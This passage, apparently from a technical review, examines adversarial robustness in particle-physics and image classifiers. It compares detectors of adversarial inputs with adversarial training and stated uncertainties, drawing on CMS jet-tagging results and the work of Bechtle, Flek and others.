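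These records are at fixed distances, but the check needs the accuracy at half the distance the detector's designers used. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that most work tests at a single distance, typically 8/255. A reader can download many of the leaderboard's models and test them at the required distance. Often this isn't necessary, because a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the distance grows. If the record at 8/255 is 75.28%, no model on the leaderboard can do better at 10/255.

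The next table shows this check for nine of the 12 detectors that failed, listed by designer. The first percentage is the implied robust accuracy, and the second is the robust accuracy of the classifier in the 2022 survey.

| Detector | Images and distance | Implied | Classifier at half the distance, 2022 | Still beyond the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Yes, the record is at most 62.12% |
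| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Yes, at most 75.28% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Yes, at most 75.28% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Yes, at most 95.23% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Yes, at most 87.28% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Very probably |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Very probably |
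| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Unclear |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% | Unclear |

The limit for Ma and Liu is the highest clean accuracy of any classifier in the L∞ CIFAR-10 ranking, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The two "very probably" verdicts depend on how quickly robust accuracy falls with distance. The L2 classifier in the survey fell from 66% at a distance of 0.85 to 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. For the verdict on Miller's detector to be wrong, a modern classifier with about 87% at 0.5 would have to keep 75% at 1.45.

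The gaps for Feinman and Yu were small enough for newer classifiers to have closed them. Ma and Liu's separate ImageNet result, an implied 68% at 1/255, probably no longer exceeds the record either. The remaining three detectors were tested on MNIST or on ImageNet with L2 distances, and the 2026 records include no comparable setting. The two detectors that passed in 2022 still pass. The survey's main conclusion therefore holds, although its count of 12 is probably a little too high now.

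The record robust accuracies may be slightly too high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. Correcting for this would lower the records and make the implausible detectors look even less plausible.

The same calculation casts doubt on the results for RADAR, the hardened detector of Lapid and colleagues. At 16/255 and a 5% false positive rate, their adaptive attacks never succeeded against most of the detectors. With a CIFAR-10 classifier that mislabels 5% of clean images, that would imply 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 15 percentage points above the record and about as good as people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small test that people agree with the original label on only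 about 90% of images after such an attack, because it visibly changes what some of them show. RADAR's results more likely reflect the weaknesses in the attack used to test it, such as the large steps.

The result reported for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 verifier is easier to believe. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed 61% of successful attacks at 8/255 and flagged 5.6% of clean images, so its implied robust accuracy is at most about 33%. Leading classifiers exceed 75% robust accuracy at twice the distance the check requires.

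### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within a given distance can defeat the system on a particular input. Their robust accuracies do not depend on the strength of anyone's attack, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021, both for CIFAR-10 and L∞ perturbations:

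| Detector's distance | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector protects against perturbations twice as large as the classifier does, with almost the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. The theorem did not guarantee this match, because computing power clearly helps with certification. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around each input, so it would not be surprising if an inefficient certified classifier were much better than the existing ones. The two kinds of system still agree to within two percentage points, which is good evidence that, with current methods, a detector gains about a factor of two in distance and little else.

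The certified detector also runs efficiently, unlike the one in the theorem. The usual way to approximate the theorem's detector is to flag any input that a certified classifier fails to certify. This flags more clean inputs than necessary, because certification can fail even when the classifier is robust on that input.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof needs a distance between individual inputs that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, as an example where this fails. Designers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make.

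CONSERVAttack has a more basic mismatch with the theorem, which needs a fixed distance ε that bounds the change to each event. Bechtle and colleagues instead limit how much the histograms and correlations of the whole dataset can change, so there is no ε to halve. For the donut experiment, the error rates alone give an implied accuracy of at most 1 − (0.212 + 0.432) = 0.356, but there is no robust classifier to compare this with.

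The perturbations of Flek and colleagues come closer to fitting the theorem, because they cap each feature's shift at three times its measurement uncertainty. If a detector withstood every perturbation within those caps, one could build a classifier that withstands every shift of up to 1.5 uncertainties. To check a claim that a detector does this, a physicist could measure how well existing classifiers handle shifts of that size. The classes in physics overlap, though, so ordinary errors would make up a large part of the classifier's total error.

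The theorem also does not apply to fixed perturbations, such as those from an oblivious attack. If an attack always turns the corner pixel white, a detector that checks this pixel would catch every image the attack produces. But it would not help build a robust classifier, because another attacker could leave the pixel alone. The construction works only if the detector handles every point within ε, including those that no existing attack produces.

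Bechtle and colleagues tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt their corrected fooling ratios. The check would matter if physicists tested a detector against every perturbation within measurement error and reported that it withstood them all.

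## Choosing between a detector, adversarial training and a stated uncertainty

Physicists who find that an attack can fool their classifier have three options. They can run a detector and drop the events it flags, retrain the classifier on adversarial events with the correct labels (adversarial training), or leave the classifier unchanged and state a larger uncertainty on the result. Bechtle and colleagues tried the first two on the same data and proposed a rule for when a larger uncertainty is necessary.

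### Ten rounds of adversarial training

Their adversarial training works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on the full set of clean events.
2. Attack the training events through that classifier, with attack settings drawn at random.
3. Add the adversarial events to the training set with their correct labels, and keep those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and save it.
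5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, always attacking the classifier from step 1.

The experiments used ten rounds on the Higgs data and five on the jets. The jet results appear only in a plot, and the table compares the defences on the Higgs data. Its last two columns are estimates that assume 1,000 background and 1,000 signal events all had the right label before the attack, and that the fooling ratio is the same for both classes.

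| Defence | Fooling ratio | Attacked background accepted as signal | Attacked signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 700 | 300 |
| Adversarial training, average of all rounds | 0.20 | 200 | 800 |
| Adversarial training, best round of each run | 0.15 | 150 | 850 |
| Detector | 0.05–0.08 | 50–80 | At most 300 |

The detector is better at keeping false signal out. It cannot recover signal that the attack has pushed out of the signal region, because flagging such an event only removes it. Adversarial training recovers most of that signal. The corrected fooling ratio does not show this difference, since it counts every flagged event as a success.

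The tests favour the detector in two ways. It was trained and tested on events from the same attack settings, while the retrained classifiers were trained on a wide range of settings and tested on one they had not specifically trained on. The corrected fooling ratio also ignores the clean events that the detector drops. Adversarial training drops no events, but it can make the classifier less accurate on clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues mention this drawback but do not measure it on the full training set.

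The test was also easy for both defences because the adversarial events targeted the original, undefended classifiers rather than the retrained ones. The 0.15 seems to depend on choosing the best round after seeing the results, so 0.20 is the fairer number.

### Adversarial training in jet tagging

Physicists had used adversarial training for several years before this comparison. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a network that identifies whether a jet came from a bottom quark, a charm quark or a lighter particle. The researchers used about 11.5 million simulated jets with 184 input values each. They altered every training batch with the fast gradient sign method, using the network's current weights, so the network never trained on an unaltered jet.

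Adversarial training barely changed performance on clean jets. The AUC for telling bottom jets from light ones was 0.946 with or without it, and the AUC for telling charm jets from light ones fell from 0.759 to 0.757. Under an attack five times as strong as the one used in training, performance on the charm task fell by 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. Stein and colleagues made new adversarial jets for each network from its own gradients, which is a harder test than the one Bechtle and colleagues used, but the attack was still a weak one because it took only a single step.

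Simulation errors don't follow a network's gradients, so resistance to such an attack does not prove that a classifier will work better on real data. In the follow-up conference paper *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, Stein calls the worst-case shifts unrealistic for this reason. The adversarially trained network also did better when all inputs shifted up or down together, and when random noise altered them. But Stein accepts that adversarial methods can hardly deal with differences between theoretical models of how jets form.

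Some evidence from recorded collisions supports adversarial training. The *HHH Whitepaper* (2024), a review of searches for triple Higgs production, describes an adversarially trained version of DeepJet, a CMS jet tagger. This version performed about as well as the ordinary one on simulated jets, and its output agreed better with real data in events containing a Z boson. The evidence for detectors is weaker, because Bechtle and colleagues measured only how many recorded events their detectors let through.

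CMS has since adopted adversarial training for its main taggers. *UParT* (Sarkar, 2024) describes an attack that shifts each feature in proportion to its gradient, so the features that matter most to the network change most. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) calls UParT the experiment's best model for identifying jets from heavy quarks. The next table, with figures from CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025), gives the share of bottom jets that each tagger identifies when it wrongly accepts 1% or 0.1% of other jets.

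| Tagger | Adversarial training | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 0.828 | 0.667 |
| RobustParT | Yes | 0.817 | 0.687 |
| ParticleNet | No | 0.858 | 0.706 |
| UParT v1 | Yes | 0.854 | 0.718 |
| UParT v2 | Yes | 0.859 | 0.734 |

RobustParT did slightly worse than the older DeepJet at 1%, possibly because of adversarial training. The taggers also differ in architecture and training data, so the table can't show whether adversarial training was the cause. It does show that adversarial training is compatible with the best performance CMS has achieved.

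### Perturbations that a detector cannot see

Adversarial training has a clear advantage when a detector cannot recognise the perturbations. In 2026, Flek and colleagues limited perturbations to measurement error. No detector could recognise them, but the team could still train classifiers on a mixture of clean and perturbed events. The table gives the signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection.

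| Task | Clean events, ordinary training | Clean events, mixed training | Perturbed events, ordinary training | Perturbed events, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.614 |
| Quark and gluon jets | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Missing momentum | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.488 |

Mixed training removed the loss on perturbed events in all three tasks. On clean events, efficiency changed by −0.010 to +0.012. A drop in efficiency from 0.490 to 0.480 would reduce a search's sensitivity by 2%, whereas a detector that rejects a fifth of both signal and background would reduce it by 11%.

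In two tasks, the retrained classifiers did better on perturbed events than on clean ones. The difference is within about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but it could also be what Stein and colleagues call label leaking. An attack chooses its shifts using the true label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the shifts. A real simulation error would offer no such clue, so a classifier that relied on it would gain less from its training than the test results imply.

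### Adversarial events as extra training data

Adversarial training can also improve a classifier on clean events when training data are scarce. Bechtle and colleagues tested this by cutting the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 and the jet training set from about 280,000 to 70,000. They trained a classifier on each reduced set, attacked the same events, added the adversarial versions to the set, and trained a new classifier from scratch. On the Higgs data, the AUC on clean test events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average.

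The gain is modest, and the experiment has no comparison with simpler ways of producing extra events, such as adding random noise. Saala makes a comparison of this kind on the reduced jet data in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*. It compares the 2025 attack that shuffles feature values, which Flek and colleagues also used to enlarge training sets, with PGD and a network that generates synthetic events. Saala describes the shuffling attack as at least competitive with them.

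Bechtle and colleagues expect larger gains on complex tasks that need more data. But CONSERVAttack works worst on small samples. Physicists who can simulate more events would probably gain more from doing that.

### Computing costs

Generating the adversarial events takes a lot of computation for either defence. If CONSERVAttack tries 100 candidate values per feature, one attack on the 150,000 Higgs training events scores up to 4.5 billion candidates over ten iterations. The detector needs one such attack, plus smaller ones on the validation and test sets, while ten rounds of adversarial training need ten attacks on the training set.

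The computation for retraining also adds up. If each round adds 0.7 adversarial events per clean event, the training set in the tenth round is eight times its original size. Over all ten rounds, the classifiers process about 48 times the original set for each pass through the data, compared with 1.7 times for a detector. A developer could stop after fewer rounds, and the networks in this study are small enough for the total to be manageable. The method of Stein and colleagues takes less computation because it needs only one extra gradient calculation per batch.

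After training, the detector becomes the option that needs more computation. An adversarially trained classifier takes no longer to run than an ordinary one, while a detector requires running a second network on every event. That hardly matters for the small Higgs network, but UParT takes at least 40 million operations per jet by Sarkar's figures, so a detector of the same size would add substantial computation. This would be a particular problem for selections that the experiment makes during collisions.

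Adversarial training and detectors also take physicists' time. After retraining a classifier, physicists have to validate and calibrate it again. If they add a detector, they have to measure the efficiency of the selection it introduces.

### A rule for assigning an uncertainty

Bechtle and colleagues propose a workflow that uses the detector to decide whether a result needs an additional uncertainty. Physicists train the classifier, attack it, train a detector, and calculate the corrected fooling ratio. They then check two conditions:

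- The corrected fooling ratio lies within the uncertainties that they have already assigned to known physical effects.
- The detector flags the same share of events in recorded data as in simulation.

If both hold, they assign no extra uncertainty. If either fails, they look for a cause they have overlooked, and if they find none, they consider adding an uncertainty. The rule does not set the size of that uncertainty.

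The first condition compares different quantities. A fooling ratio is a share of all attacked events, while a physical uncertainty usually applies to an expected count or an efficiency. In the search described earlier, the classifier accepts 400 of 40,000 background events. If a corrected fooling ratio of 0.05 held at that strict selection, it would look similar to a 5% uncertainty but would raise the accepted background from 400 to 2,400 events. Physicists would need to convert the ratio into a change in the expected count before making the comparison.

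Training the detector on only one kind of attack creates a more serious problem. Suppose the attack fools the classifier on 70% of events, and the detector catches 90% of those while flagging 20% of clean events. The next table shows what happens if a simulation error affects a tenth of the recorded events.

| Simulation error | Corrected fooling ratio from the test | True corrected fooling ratio | Flagged in simulation | Flagged in data |
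|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the training attack | 0.07 | 0.07 | 20% | 27% |
| Leaves no trace the detector knows | 0.07 | 0.56 | 20% | 20% |

The rule works for the error that resembles the attack, because the data contain too many flagged events. The other error is eight times as harmful but still meets both conditions. A pass therefore shows that the classifier is safe from errors similar to the attack, but gives little information about other errors. The 0.56 is probably too pessimistic, since the undetectable perturbations that physicists have found so far changed only 2–3% of labels, but the rule does not test for that.

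*A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) examined physics classifiers trained to give the same output for two different simulations of the same process. The training greatly reduced the usual estimate of the uncertainty, which is the difference between the two simulations. A third simulation, not used in training, showed that the true uncertainty was significantly larger than this estimate. The paper warns that until physicists know every source of the uncertainty, there will be another variation outside the training set.

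A fairer version of the rule would test the detector on kinds of error left out of its training. Physicists could train it on CONSERVAttack, then measure the corrected fooling ratio on the shuffling attack, on perturbations within measurement error and on events from a different simulation program, and use the largest value.

### Measuring the uncertainty directly

The 2026 study by Flek and colleagues offers a procedure that produces a number:

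1. Decide how far each feature may shift, based on how precisely the instrument measures it, before seeing any effect on the classifier.
2. Perturb the simulated events within those limits.
3. Check that the histograms and correlations are unchanged, and that a detector does no better than guessing.
4. Run the original classifier on the perturbed events, and use its loss of performance as the uncertainty.

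In this procedure, a successful detector disqualifies the perturbed events, whereas in the workflow of Bechtle and colleagues it lowers the estimated uncertainty.

For top-quark pairs, the loss of signal efficiency gives an uncertainty of 3.3%. With the C&W-style attack, the efficiency fell to 0.572, which gives an uncertainty of 4.7%. The two results agree within statistical error, but a stronger attack could give a larger uncertainty. Flek and colleagues call the estimate conservative and stress that it does not mean the result is biased.

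The smallest network had the largest relative loss, 3.3% against about 2% for the other two. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies heavily on a few features, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. This is plausible, but the three networks also had different tasks and slightly different limits on the perturbations.

Whether a stated uncertainty is cheaper than a detector depends on the size of the background. Using the approximate sensitivity S/√(B + σ²), a detector that rejects 20% of both signal and background does as much harm as a background uncertainty of half the square root of B:

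| Expected background events | Uncertainty that costs the same as the detector |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 events, or 5% |
| 400 | 10 events, or 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 50 events, or 0.5% |

These figures are for a detector that removes the uncertainty completely. In practice some would remain, so the uncertainty must be larger than these figures before a detector is worth using. With 100 background events, stating a 3% uncertainty clearly loses less sensitivity than using a detector. With 10,000, a 3% uncertainty would reduce the sensitivity by more than two thirds, so physicists have a strong reason to reduce it with adversarial training or a detector.

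### Testing events one at a time

When a search finds only a few candidate events, physicists can test each one without dropping any. *MiniFool* describes an attack that balances the size of the perturbation, measured in units of the experimental uncertainty, against how far it moves the classifier's score. Physicists repeat the attack with all the uncertainties multiplied by a factor s. If an event's label changes only when s is much larger than 1, the label is robust.

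The test case was IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole, which reported seven candidate tau neutrinos in 2024 with an expected background of 0.5 events. At s = 1, a 10% uncertainty in each recorded signal, one of the seven changed label. The other six changed only at about s = 10, an uncertainty of roughly 100%, which the experiment rules out. In simulation, background events that the classifier had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed label at s = 1 or below. The candidate that changed at s = 1 therefore looks like background, which is consistent with the expected 0.5 events, but seven events are too few to confirm the method.

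This attack can take a few seconds per event. At two seconds each, attacking the 150,000 Higgs training events would take three and a half days on one workstation, so the attack suits a short list of candidates better than a training set.

### Which option suits which situation

| Situation | Suggested choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attacker, people can review flagged inputs | Adversarially trained classifier, plus a detector trained on adaptive attacks | A false alarm costs a reviewer's time, and the input is not lost |
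| Hostile attacker, no review | Adversarially trained classifier alone, unless rejecting clean inputs does little harm | Adaptive attacks get past most detectors, and every false alarm is a lost input |
| Simulation error, rare signal, many features | Adversarial training and a stated uncertainty | Both keep nearly all the signal |
| Simulation error, rare signal, few features | Stated uncertainty, with simple cuts as a cross-check | Adversarial events lie among the signal, where a detector would reject both |
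| Simulation error, common signal, many features | Adversarial training, and a detector if the number of adversarial events could exceed its break-even point | The experiment can spare some events, but must measure the detector's efficiency in each region |
| Simulation error, common signal, few features | Direct comparison of several features at once, then a stated uncertainty | There are enough events to find many errors without a detector |
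| A few candidate events that people can examine | A test of each event, as in *MiniFool* | No event is dropped automatically |

For every row about simulation errors, physicists can also run a detector without dropping any events. They would compare the share of flagged events in data and simulation, and look at where in feature space any excess lies. This takes computing time but loses no signal. It can reveal errors that resemble the training attack, and the stated uncertainty covers some of the errors that a detector would miss.

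Having many features is only a rough guide to whether a detector will work, since detectors failed on realistic perturbations even with 300 inputs. Before dropping any events, a physicist should test the detector on perturbations within the measurement uncertainty. If it does no better than guessing on those, its success against CONSERVAttack is a poor reason to give up signal.
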